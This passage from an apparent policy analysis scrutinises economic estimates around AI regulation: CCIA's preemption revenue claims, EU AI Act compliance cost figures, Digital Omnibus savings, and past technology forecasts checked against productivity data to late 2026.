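Penn Wharton's projection comes from Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. He used a task-based model in which about 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, companies eventually automate 23% of the exposed work, and labour costs on that work fall by 25% at first and 40% later. He projected how fast AI will spread by combining the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones.

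Arnon's paper does not mention state laws or regulation. He measured the 1.5% against an economy without AI, and nothing in his model changes if Congress preempts state law. If anything, his adoption curves reflect ordinary American conditions, in which states regulated earlier technologies too. States had enacted all 131 AI laws that CCIA counts before he published in September 2025. His 1.5% is therefore a better estimate of what AI would add without preemption than of what preemption would add.

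He also expected a slower start than Wagener's even spread. In his projection, AI adds 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027 and about 0.2 points at the peak in the early 2030s. Filling in the years between his published rates gives revenue of roughly $510 billion over the decade, about $50 billion less than CCIA's figure.

Arnon made his own "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA thus credits preemption with more money than its own source expects from AI as a whole, although the two figures are not quite comparable because deficits also depend on spending. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, lists several ways AI could affect the budget besides raising GDP, including higher interest rates, which make government debt more expensive, and lower mortality,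 which would mean paying pensions for longer.

### The $39 billion

CCIA's smaller figure concerns companies that sell professional services to the federal government, such as consultants and accountants. The government spent about $126 billion on them in fiscal year 2024, or $1.3 trillion over a decade. Wagener multiplied a 15% productivity gain among workers who use AI, taken from CCIA's research, by a 20% increase in adoption. This gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

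This calculation is at least an estimate of preemption's marginal effect, because it counts only the adoption that uniform rules would add. But Wagener offered the 20% as a hypothetical and gave no evidence for it. The multiplication is also correct only if another 20% of all the contractors' staff start using AI. About 40% of American workers already use generative AI at work, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. If adoption among contractors rose by a fifth from that level, only another 8% of staff would use AI, and the saving would be about $16 billion. The government would get all of that saving only if contractors passed it on in full through lower prices.

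The estimate inconsistently assumes that preemption raises adoption by 20% among contractors but causes all the adoption that affects output in the rest of the economy. If preemption raised adoption by 20% everywhere, it would account for a sixth of the resulting gain, or about $94 billion of the $561 billion.

### What preemption's share might be

A better estimate would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gain that depends on preemption. Nobody has measured that share, but one can calculate how long a delay each share implies. Using CCIA's even spread, if state laws delayed AI's gains by one year nationwide, the federal government would lose about $97 billion over the decade.

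| Share of the gain due to preemption | Federal revenue, 2026–2035 | National delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28 billion | 3½ months |
| 10% | $56 billion | 7 months |
| 25% | $140 billion | 18 months |
| 100% (CCIA) | $561 billion | The whole decade |

To choose among these rows, researchers would need to know how long state laws delay companies' adoption of AI. They could compare adoption in states with strict laws in force and similar states without them, and check whether developers delay or withhold products in the strict states. They would also need to know how far a delay in one state spreads to others, since a one-year delay confined to states that produce a tenth of national output would cost only about $10 billion. They would then have to subtract the cost of whatever federal rule replaced the state laws.

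The share of the gain attributed to preemption matters for Wagener's suggestions on how to spend the money. One was a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen, which would leave $3 billion of the $600 billion. If preemption accounts for 10% of the gain, it would raise about $95 billion, including the full $39 billion of contract savings, and the cheques would add about $500 billion to deficits.

CCIA's best defence is that Penn Wharton's total is too low. Wagener chose it as the most conservative of four projections, and AI has improved a lot since Arnon made it. Goldman Sachs projected a gain of $4.5 trillion a year by 2035, nearly seven times as much. With that total, preemption would need to account for only about 15% of the gain to bring in $561 billion. The argument is coherent, but it needs evidence for the 15%. Without that evidence, using Goldman's total makes the error larger, because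 CCIA's method would credit preemption with about $3.8 trillion of revenue.

### Do different state rules delay adoption?

Wagener described three ways fragmented rules could slow AI down. Developers would spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. Each state would become a smaller market, which would reduce the incentive to invest. And if one state let people sue over a type of tool, that tool could become too risky to sell or insure anywhere in the country. He expected each state to pass two or three AI laws a year until adoption slowed "to a crawl".

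These mechanisms are plausible, and part of his argument is about laws that states have not yet passed. But his evidence is a count of bills. By July 2025 state legislators had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131 of them. According to CCIA's table, Texas enacted 12, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, and California 3. The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, because it would make North Dakota about three times as burdensome as California. It also doesn't distinguish laws that bind developers from laws that cover, say, a state agency's own use of AI.

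McDermott Will & Emery, a law firm that advises companies, gave a more moderate account at about the same time. Its *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* described existing AI regulation as "limited to a handful of states". The firm expected overlapping requirements to make compliance difficult if more states followed, which supports Wagener's concern about the future. However, Wagener named no two state laws that contradict each other. Where rules differ but do not conflict, a developer can build one product that meets the strictest of them, which is much cheaper than building fifty.

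The FRONTIER Act would also leave much of the problem he described in place. His main example is a consulting firm whose California and Texas offices cannot use the same AI tool. Under the bill, states would still set the rules for companies that use AI, and under Trahan's floor they could also set stronger rules for developers. Even if the $600 billion estimate were right for the ten-year ban, it would not apply to this bill.

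### What the official forecasters say

Wagener urged Congress to count the $600 billion in "fiscal impact scores", the official estimates of how a bill would affect the budget. The Congressional Budget Office produces those scores, and it does not appear to have published one that attributes extra revenue to preemption.

CBO does, however, account for AI in its general forecast. Its February 2026 projections assume that AI will raise multifactor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. That adds up to about 1% after ten years. CBO bases its projections on current law, which does not include preemption, so it expects AI to raise output, and therefore tax revenue, even if the states keep their laws. Repeating CCIA's calculation with the new projections would also count part of AI's gain twice.

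The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, has not estimated the economic effect of preempting state AI laws, though it had more reason than CBO to credit deregulation because the White House wants Congress to preempt those laws. Its chapter on AI mentions the December 2025 order against state AI laws but does not estimate the order's effect. The chapter lists Penn Wharton's 1.5% among estimates that range from about 1% to 45% of GDP. Separately, the council estimates that the administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, but that estimate covers the whole economy.

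In the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), the administration forecasts that labour productivity will grow by 2.9% a year until 2036, up from an average of 2.1% between 1953 and 2019. It attributes the increase to AI, deregulation and tax cuts without dividing it among them. Deregulation alone would explain the entire increase at the top of the Council's range for its effect, while at the bottom more than half would have to come from AI and tax policy.

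## The EU AI Act and the counting of compliance costs

The estimates for Colorado and for preemption started with a percentage of an industry or of a whole economy. Regulators usually list what a rule requires companies to do instead, estimate the time and fees for each duty, and multiply by the number of companies or products the rule covers. In the dispute over the European Union's AI Act, the two sides used the same cost per system but arrived at totals that differ more than tenfold.

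The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, lending and border control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and published an impact assessment alongside it.

### Hours, fees and the cost of one system

The Commission took its figures from a study it had ordered, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated the cost of five duties for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They broke each duty into tasks such as checking data, holding meetings and training staff. For each task, they took a standard time published by the German government, which varies with difficulty, and valued it at €32 an hour, the EU average for the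 information and communication industry. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

| Duty | Hours | Staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

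The total is 17.22% of the development cost, and less than half of it is paperwork. The 343 hours of paperwork cost about €11,000, a fifth of a specialist's working year costs €12,800, and security testing costs another €5,000.

Companies told Renda and colleagues that the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low, and most experts at one of the study's workshops agreed. The researchers kept the figure because wages vary so much across the EU. Doubling it would raise the cost per system to about €53,000.

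Renda and colleagues then subtracted the cost of what companies would do anyway, which officials call the "business as usual" factor. They had no direct measure of this, so they estimated each industry's preparedness from an index of how much data it works with. They assumed that the best-prepared industry, IT, would avoid half the cost and that the others would gradually catch up. By 2025 the average discount is 36%, which brings the cost per system down to €18,629. The index ranks the industries, but the size of the discount depends on the assumed 50% limit.

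The researchers inferred the number of AI systems in Europe from spending because nobody had a list. Their higher market forecast put EU spending on AI at €66.3 billion in 2025, enough for about 390,000 systems at €170,000 each. They assumed that 10% would be high-risk, which gives 39,000 systems and a cost of €726 million in 2025. Their lower forecast gives a cost of €347 million.

Spending is a weak guide to the number of AI systems. The researchers assumed that a system costing a tenth as much to build would also cost a tenth as much to make compliant, but a developer has to read the law and document the system whatever its price. Many companies now build small applications on top of another firm's general-purpose model, which is much cheaper than commissioning a custom system. The same spending can therefore produce more systems, and a higher compliance bill, than the researchers allowed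 for.

### What the Commission counted

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission used the same study but counted fewer of its costs. Officials left out robustness and accuracy, reasoning that developers have to make sure their products work whether or not a law requires it. They listed human oversight separately, as a cost of €5,000–8,000 a year for the organisations that use the systems. The other three duties cost a little over €10,000. Officials subtracted a third for what companies would normally do anyway and put the cost at €6,000–7,000 per system.

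One estimate put the cost of complying with the Act at 4–5% of an AI system's development cost, or about €3 billion in 2025 if the Act covered all AI. No more than 5–15% of applications were expected to be high-risk, which lowers the total to €100–500 million. Outside checks on some systems would add about €100 million.

The Commission calculated its total as if every developer already tested its products. That is a reasonable assumption for most developers, but the EU imposed the duty partly because some don't test. According to the Commission's table, a developer that didn't already test for accuracy and security would pay up to €10,733 more per system.

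### The €31 billion

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He wrote that the Commission's impact assessment had found a 17% overhead on all AI spending.

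The supporting study's tables reproduce his total. Under the higher market forecast, EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 comes to €182 billion, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. This is what compliance would cost if every AI system in Europe were high-risk and no company already met any of the requirements.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study, disputed both assumptions. It pointed out that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that even for those, the 17% applies in full only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. With 10% of systems covered and a discount for what companies already do, the study's figures for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth of Mueller's total. A Commission official made the same point about coverage to Tech Monitor,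 calling the costs in Mueller's report "largely overstated".

Both objections are correct. Mueller had also counted about 35% of the economy by value as high-risk, including all of education, finance and health. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within those industries. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not software that plans timetables.

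CEPS's reply was weaker on the cost of certification, because it compared the €31 billion only with the cost of the duties. Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to show that the system complies. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination would cost €16,800–23,000 per system and €727 million in total in 2025, as much as the duties themselves. Including it raises their five-year total to €4.4 billion. That total is probably too high, though, because the Commission's proposal let most developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

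CEPS also objected to Mueller's warning that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, suggesting that he had added two of its figures together. But the study itself contains that sum. Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost at €264,400–401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and €216,000–319,000 for one with 50, if the firm had to set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for how it develops and checks its products. Much of this cost does not recur.

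The number of firms that would need a new quality management system was also disputed. Commission staff said that most AI companies already had one, so counting the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The claim is plausible for makers of medical devices, which already need such a system, but less so for a start-up selling software that ranks job applicants, since few rules required such a firm to have one before the Act.

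### One unit cost, many totals

Mueller said the debate came down to what share of AI systems would be high-risk. The table applies the study's two unit costs, with and without the discount for usual practice, to its higher forecast for 2025.

| Share of AI covered | Systems covered | Cost at €18,629 each | Cost at €29,277 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,500 | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion |
| 10% | 39,000 | €0.7 billion | €1.1 billion |
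| 15% | 58,500 | €1.1 billion | €1.7 billion |
| 35% | 136,000 | €2.5 billion | €4.0 billion |
| 100% | 390,000 | €7.3 billion | €11.4 billion |

The Act's text rules out the bottom row, but which of the other rows is right depends on how many companies build or buy AI for the uses the Act lists. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the true share was unknown and would change in response to the law, since developers can move their investment to products it doesn't cover.

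A later industry estimate falls between the extremes. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, quotes the trade body DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. At €18,629 per system, that would cover about 177,000 systems, or 45% of the projected market. Either far more systems are high-risk than the Commission expected, or compliance costs far more per system, or DIGITALEUROPE counted duties that the 2021 study did not. The Act as adopted does contain such duties, including some for developers of general-purpose models.

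### The savings from the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also cited possible savings of a further €150 billion a year from digital identity wallets for businesses, a separate proposal unrelated to AI rules. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a total of up to €6,055 million by 2029 in the Commission's supporting documents. Most of these savings would come from changes to laws other than the AI Act, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity.

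The AI Act's part is much smaller. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission estimated that its changes to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year:

- €222.75 million from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI;
- €68–204 million from applying the high-risk rules later;
- €2.5 million from extending simpler rules for small firms to slightly larger ones.

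The €429.5 million total uses the top of the range for the delay. Using the bottom would give about €293 million. If the full €429.5 million recurred for three years, it would come to €1.3 billion, around a quarter of the €5 billion.

The top of the range for the delay is exactly three times the bottom, so officials probably reused their 2021 assumption that 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk. The saving on staff training equals €50 for each of 4.455 million firms, which is 13.5% of 33 million. The EU has about 33 million businesses, and 13.5% of those with ten or more employees used AI in 2024. If officials multiplied these two figures, they applied a rate for larger firms to millions of sole traders and very small businesses, as Public First did with its British survey, and overestimated the saving.

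The saving from the delay also differs from the other savings because it can't recur every year until 2029. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the final law, they apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A company that has to comply 16 months later avoids 16 months of running costs but still has to pay the set-up costs.

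Firms that were ready on time saved even less, because the law delaying the deadline took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Many other firms had probably stopped preparing once the Commission proposed the delay, and nobody knows how much they had already spent.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the changes, describing them as technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, arguing that other effects could outweigh the savings. For staff training, for example, officials counted the money companies would save but not the cost of mistakes that trained staff would have avoided. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change to the training rules.

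Niestadt reports that officials also acknowledged that several compliance costs could be higher than they had estimated in 2021. That supports critics who thought the first assessment was too low. It would also make postponing the rules look more valuable, since any cost officials add to their estimate for the original Act counts as a saving when they delay it.

### California's count

California officials used the same method to estimate the cost of risk assessments under their privacy rules, and their total depends just as heavily on the number of firms. The cost would be $354 million if every business covered by the state's privacy law had to do an assessment. The middle scenario of $177 million is half that, so it in effect assumes that half the businesses would need one.

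The separate rules on automated decisions changed more. The California Privacy Protection Agency first estimated that they would cost businesses about $834 million in the first year. Before adopting the rules in July 2025, the agency limited them to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions and dropped behavioural advertising from their scope, and its estimate fell to about $143 million.

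The second estimate is more than 80% lower than the first because it covers different rules, so the drop doesn't show that the first was wrong. An opponent who quoted the $834 million after July 2025 would be giving the estimated cost of rules that California never adopted. Similarly, the €31 billion is the estimated cost of an AI Act that covers every system, an option the Commission considered and rejected.

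### What the count can attribute

Compliance cost accounting addresses the legislator's question more directly than any of the earlier methods, because it compares companies with and without one rule. It subtracts the cost of usual practice to try to estimate what companies would spend without the rule. A critic who thinks 27 hours is too little for human oversight can change that number in the European study and work out a new total, whereas nobody could trace the 1% in the Colorado forecast to a duty in the law.

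The Act's estimated cost depends on the counterfactual. The Commission measured it against a Europe with no AI legislation, but it also expected national governments to pass their own laws if the EU did not act. Compared with that case, the Act might have saved money for companies selling in several countries.

The estimated cost of a law also depends on which laws came before it. Renda and colleagues excluded from the AI Act's cost any work that companies already did to comply with the GDPR. If the AI Act had come first, that shared work would have counted as a cost of the AI Act, and the GDPR's estimated cost would have been lower.

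The method also leaves out several costs. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice, though companies said they would need it and lawyers charged €250–1,600 an hour. They also excluded the income companies lose while waiting for certification, which they called a major opportunity cost. Some firms also said they might avoid high-risk products altogether. A firm that gives up a product pays nothing to comply, so if a rule drove every developer out of a market, the method would put the rule's cost at zero.

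According to ITIF's (2021) summary of Mueller's report, his €31 billion estimate left out similar costs, including deterred investment in start-ups, slower use of digital tools and entrepreneurs moving abroad. The estimate was far too high for the costs it counted, but the costs it left out may not be small. Researchers can look for those only after a law applies, as they have for the GDPR.

The Commission's count also leaves out benefits. The Commission argued that people and companies would use more AI if they trusted it, but did not estimate how much more. Its example was hospitals that were slow to adopt uncertified software for diagnosing COVID-19 from scans. The only large figure for benefits is in a footnote, which cites a European Parliament study that found a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That GDP gain is nearly 600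 times the Commission's highest estimate of annual compliance costs. But the study compared one EU framework with many national ones, and it appeared before officials had written the Act's duties, so the Commission was right not to set this figure against its costs.

As with Colorado's law, some of the Act's benefits would not show up in GDP. Officials considered recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. If the Act forced that product off the market, output would fall slightly. The Commission accepted that loss because it judged that the right not to face discrimination should come first.

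## Past forecasts for new technologies, checked against outcomes

Nobody can yet check what AI will have added to an economy by 2035, but forecasters made similar claims for earlier technologies, and some of their target dates have passed. To keep the comparison fair, this section includes any forecast that gives a number, has a target date that has passed or is close, and has a measurable outcome, whether it proved too high or too low. This rule excludes the best-known forecast for 5G mobile networks, because its target year is 2035.

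Mobile phones are the classic case of a forecast that was too low. In the early 1980s the American phone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many would be in use by 2000, and McKinsey forecast about 900,000, *The Economist* reported in 1999. By 2000 Americans alone had more than 100 million. McKinsey had looked at the heavy, expensive phones of the time and did not foresee how much they would improve. The British officials who assumed no significant improvement in AI's capabilities could be making the same mistake.

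### McKinsey and the internet of things

In 2015 McKinsey estimated that the internet of things, meaning sensors and machines that exchange data with computers over a network, could create $3.9–11.1 trillion of economic value a year by 2025. The firm's later report, *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021), cut that range to $2.8–6.3 trillion, lowering the midpoint by about 40%.

McKinsey used the same method both times. For each of more than 100 uses, such as predicting when a factory machine will fail, experts estimated what share of potential users would adopt it and how much each would gain. Analysts then multiplied these figures by the size of the activity. The method resembles the task-based models behind today's projections of AI's total economic gains, and its results depend just as heavily on how fast people adopt the technology.

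Slower adoption accounted for three-quarters of the cut to the top of the range, and smaller gains per use for the rest. The technology itself mostly worked, but about 70% of manufacturers had not got beyond trials, and too many organisations had treated the devices as an IT project without changing how they operated.

Not every revision was downward, as these examples show.

| Setting ($ billion a year) | 2020, as estimated in 2015 | 2020, as estimated in 2021 | 2025, as estimated in 2015 | 2025, as estimated in 2021 |
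|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 | 200–350 | 280–520 |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 | 60–140 | 90–230 |
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 | 1,200–3,700 | 690–1,750 |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 | 210–740 | 210–340 |
| All nine settings | 1,100–3,600 | 740–1,600 | 3,900–11,100 | 2,800–6,300 |

McKinsey's 2015 forecast for homes was too low because people bought robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices faster than the firm expected. Adoption in rich countries rose from 3% to 10%.

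The vehicles row is a rough check on forecasts for driverless cars, though it also covers maintenance and insurance. The top of its range for 2020 fell by 74%. Chui and colleagues explained that autonomous driving had proved harder than expected for technical and regulatory reasons, but they did not estimate how much of the shortfall came from each. Companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities, so the forecasters were more wrong about timing than about whether the technology would work.

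The 2021 figures are also estimates. McKinsey's headline figure of $1.6 trillion in value captured by users in 2020 comes from the same kind of expert judgement as the forecast, not from measurement. Elsewhere the report gives $1.3 trillion for the same year, and $1.6 trillion is the top of the range in its own breakdown. The case therefore meets only part of the rule, because the date has passed but the only available outcome is a second estimate from the same firm. McKinsey still deserves credit for publishing a lower figure, particularly as it has advised more than 350 clients on these devices.

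Chui and colleagues estimated that up to 74% of the value in 2030, or about $9.3 trillion a year, requires devices from different makers to work together. Their report lists 14 factors that influence adoption and impact, including cost, security and staff skills, and much of the same money depends on those as well. A campaigner for compulsory technical standards could therefore mislead readers by presenting the full $9.3 trillion as dependent on the law.

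### Why value to users is not GDP

McKinsey's estimate, in the trillions, measures what the devices are worth to everyone who uses them. It includes consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Chui and colleagues state that the estimate is not a contribution to GDP, which counts what people pay for final goods and services.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner costs £250 and saves its owner time worth £600 to them. An estimate like McKinsey's would count the £600. GDP rises by £250 at most, and by less if the country imported the machine. If the household then stops paying a cleaner, and the cleaner does not find other work, GDP could fall even though the household is better off.

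Dividing McKinsey's $11.1 trillion estimate by world GDP does not give a growth rate, because the two measure different quantities. McKinsey also warned that its estimates overlap, so readers should not add them together, and that it had not adjusted them for risk.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion

PwC's *Sizing the prize*, first published in 2017, estimated that AI could raise GDP by up to $15.7 trillion in 2030, in 2016 prices. Of that, $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more as AI made products better and more personal.

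PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) estimated AI's effect on productivity from past data, scored products by how much AI could improve them, and entered both results into a model of the world economy. In the baseline, world GDP grows from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, and AI raises the 2030 figure by 14%. For consumer gains, the model converts value to users, such as time saved and better quality, into spending. PwC found quality the hardest element to convert into a model input because little research had quantified it.

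PwC's forecast for 2030 implies that the world economy would grow about 3% a year without new AI and 4% with it. Actual growth, measured at market exchange rates, averaged roughly 2.7% a year from 2016 to 2025. To reach PwC's total, world output would have to grow more than 6% a year from 2026 to 2030.

That gap does not prove PwC wrong, because the pandemic reduced output and PwC's figures assume no such shock. PwC warns in its technical report that the results may not appear directly in growth figures, since trade policy, financial crises and other events could strengthen or cancel AI's effect. Growth figures published in 2030 therefore cannot confirm or refute the $15.7 trillion estimate. If AI does add a lot by then, much of the gain will come from language models that hardly existed when PwC did its calculations.

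When PwC varied some of its assumptions, its lowest estimate was still a gain of $11.2 trillion, or 9.8%, with the world taking until 2040 to reach the level of adoption PwC had expected by 2030. Seven years later, PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gave a much wider range. Its headline figure is close to the old one, but for 2035, and the gain falls to 8% or 1% in scenarios with less trust and cooperation, as Our Today reported. The headline figures are not strictly comparable, because the new baseline leaves AI out while the old one included AI's past growth. Still, 1–15% reflects the uncertainty more realistically than 9.8–14%.

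In its new scenarios, PwC assumes the effect of trust on growth rather than measuring it. Because PwC links the bigger figures to trust and clear governance, a supporter of regulation could still use them to argue that good rules are worth 14% of world GDP.

### Solow's remark and the surge after 1995

The spread of computers is a better test than either of these forecasts, because statisticians measured American productivity throughout it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

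Growth in output per hour then rose to nearly 3% a year in the decade after 1995. It later fell to an average of 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If someone had extended the old trend in 1995, actual output per hour in 2005 would have been about 15% higher than their forecast. Extending the new trend in 2005 would have produced an equally large overestimate. Each error is as large as the highest gain that British ministers have claimed for AI over ten years.

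Delays like the one before 1995 are common with general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe how capabilities improve and costs fall first, then investment follows, and measured productivity gains can come years later. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) applied Solow's line to AI and predicted that the data would not change until companies stop cutting costs and start building. The comparison is useful but proves little, because the statistics of 1987 would have looked the same if computers had never raised productivity.

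### Growth accounting

To work out how much of a surge came from computers, economists use growth accounting, which Solow set out in 1957. It splits growth in output into three parts:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share of income × growth in labour) + remainder

The remainder is multifactor productivity growth. Economists weight each input by its share of income because they assume firms pay for it roughly what it adds to output.

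In the year to the third quarter of 2026, for example, American businesses outside farming raised output by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%, according to BLS. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter. The release has no figure for capital, so the table assumes that capital grew by 3%.

| Source of growth | Growth in the year | Share of income | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
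| Labour | 0.2% | 52.7% | 0.1 |
| Capital | 3% (assumed) | 47.3% | 1.4 |
| Remainder | | | 1.1 |
| Output | 2.6% | | 2.6 |

The remainder depends on how well statisticians measure everything else. If capital grew by 4% instead of 3%, the remainder would be 0.6 points.

To credit a technology with part of the growth, economists divide capital into types. Suppose AI servers, data centres and software earned 2% of business income and their stock grew by 30%. They would account for 0.6 of the 1.4 percentage points. If AI also helped staff work better in ways its price does not reflect, that gain would be in the remainder, together with improvements in management and any errors in the data.

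Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 2.6% in the second. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that companies' growing use of information technology and faster progress in making computers together explained about two-thirds of the increase.

The formula credibly estimates how much growth came through computers, but it can't isolate the effect of a law. Congress rewrote American telecommunications law in 1996 and barred new taxes on internet access in 1998, and the United States agreed with other countries to remove tariffs on computer equipment. Any of these policies may have led companies to buy more computers. Because the formula has no term for policy, its estimate of computers' contribution would be the same whether companies bought them because of a tax rule or because prices were falling.

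Growth accounting does not estimate what would have happened without the technology. Without computers, companies would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have added to output.

Western Europe could buy the same computers, yet its productivity growth slowed after 1995. Economists have suggested reasons including lower investment in computing, less flexible labour markets and planning rules that kept shops small. Some of these are policies, so law may well have mattered a great deal. But researchers have to compare countries or industries to find out, because dividing growth into capital, labour and a remainder would give the same result under any of these explanations.

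### What the productivity data show of AI by late 2026

American labour productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The current cycle was nearly three years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

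That timing is one reason Federal Reserve staff give AI little credit so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

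The clearest sign of AI is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That is about 6 points above the sector's average growth of 7.68% a year since 2010. Information companies produce roughly a twentieth of American GDP, so the extra growth would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

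A rise in output per worker may not show that people are working better with AI. Data centres employ few people and contain very expensive equipment, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody in the rest of the economy completes a task any faster. In growth accounting, most of that gain would count as a contribution from capital.

Soto and colleagues looked for a wider effect by grouping industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity appears to grow faster in more exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI had already had a large effect on productivity, the gap should have widened. A programmer who writes code 10% faster does not make a company 10% more productive if the delay is in testing or approval. They also cite surveys, including *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero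 and colleagues, 2026), which suggest that use is still shallow even where many firms report using AI.

Other attempts to find an economy-wide effect have had weak or mixed results. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found evidence that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. They had to infer AI's effect because the US national accounts do not record it separately.

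Soto and colleagues note two other measurement problems. Gains from AI may appear in the industry that buys it instead of the one that sells it, and falling prices can distort estimates of output in services.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data, concluding that AI's gains were beginning to show. Managers probably agree, since they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Both arguments are reasonable, but the revision is weak evidence. It raised measured productivity growth because statisticians lowered their count of hours worked and left output unchanged, and the lower count could reflect AI or many other things.

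The revisions are also large compared with the effect that economists are looking for. In March BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point increase is about what Arnon, in the Penn Wharton projection, expects AI to add to annual growth at its peak in the early 2030s. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported growth of 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and BLS revised the figure to 2.4% a month later.

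### The error to expect in a ten-year figure

These few cases suggest a minimum error rate, though not a precise one. The British officials' middle estimate is that AI will raise labour productivity by 10.1% over ten years. The gain would be about 6% if they overestimated AI by the same proportion as McKinsey overestimated the internet of things as a whole, and nearly 15% if they underestimated it by the same proportion as McKinsey underestimated devices in the home. McKinsey corrected its forecasts only halfway through the period they covered, so the final errors may be larger.

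A ten-year total for a new technology could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Estimates for a single industry or use are even less reliable. McKinsey's original midpoint for vehicles in 2020 was about three times its later estimate, and its forecast for mobile phones was too low by a factor of more than 100.

Some of this error cancels when an economist compares two policies, because a loss stated as a percentage of AI's gain, like Public First's 43%, can be right even if the estimated total gain is wrong. But these percentages have their own error, because they usually depend on adoption, which McKinsey's experts misjudged more than any other input.

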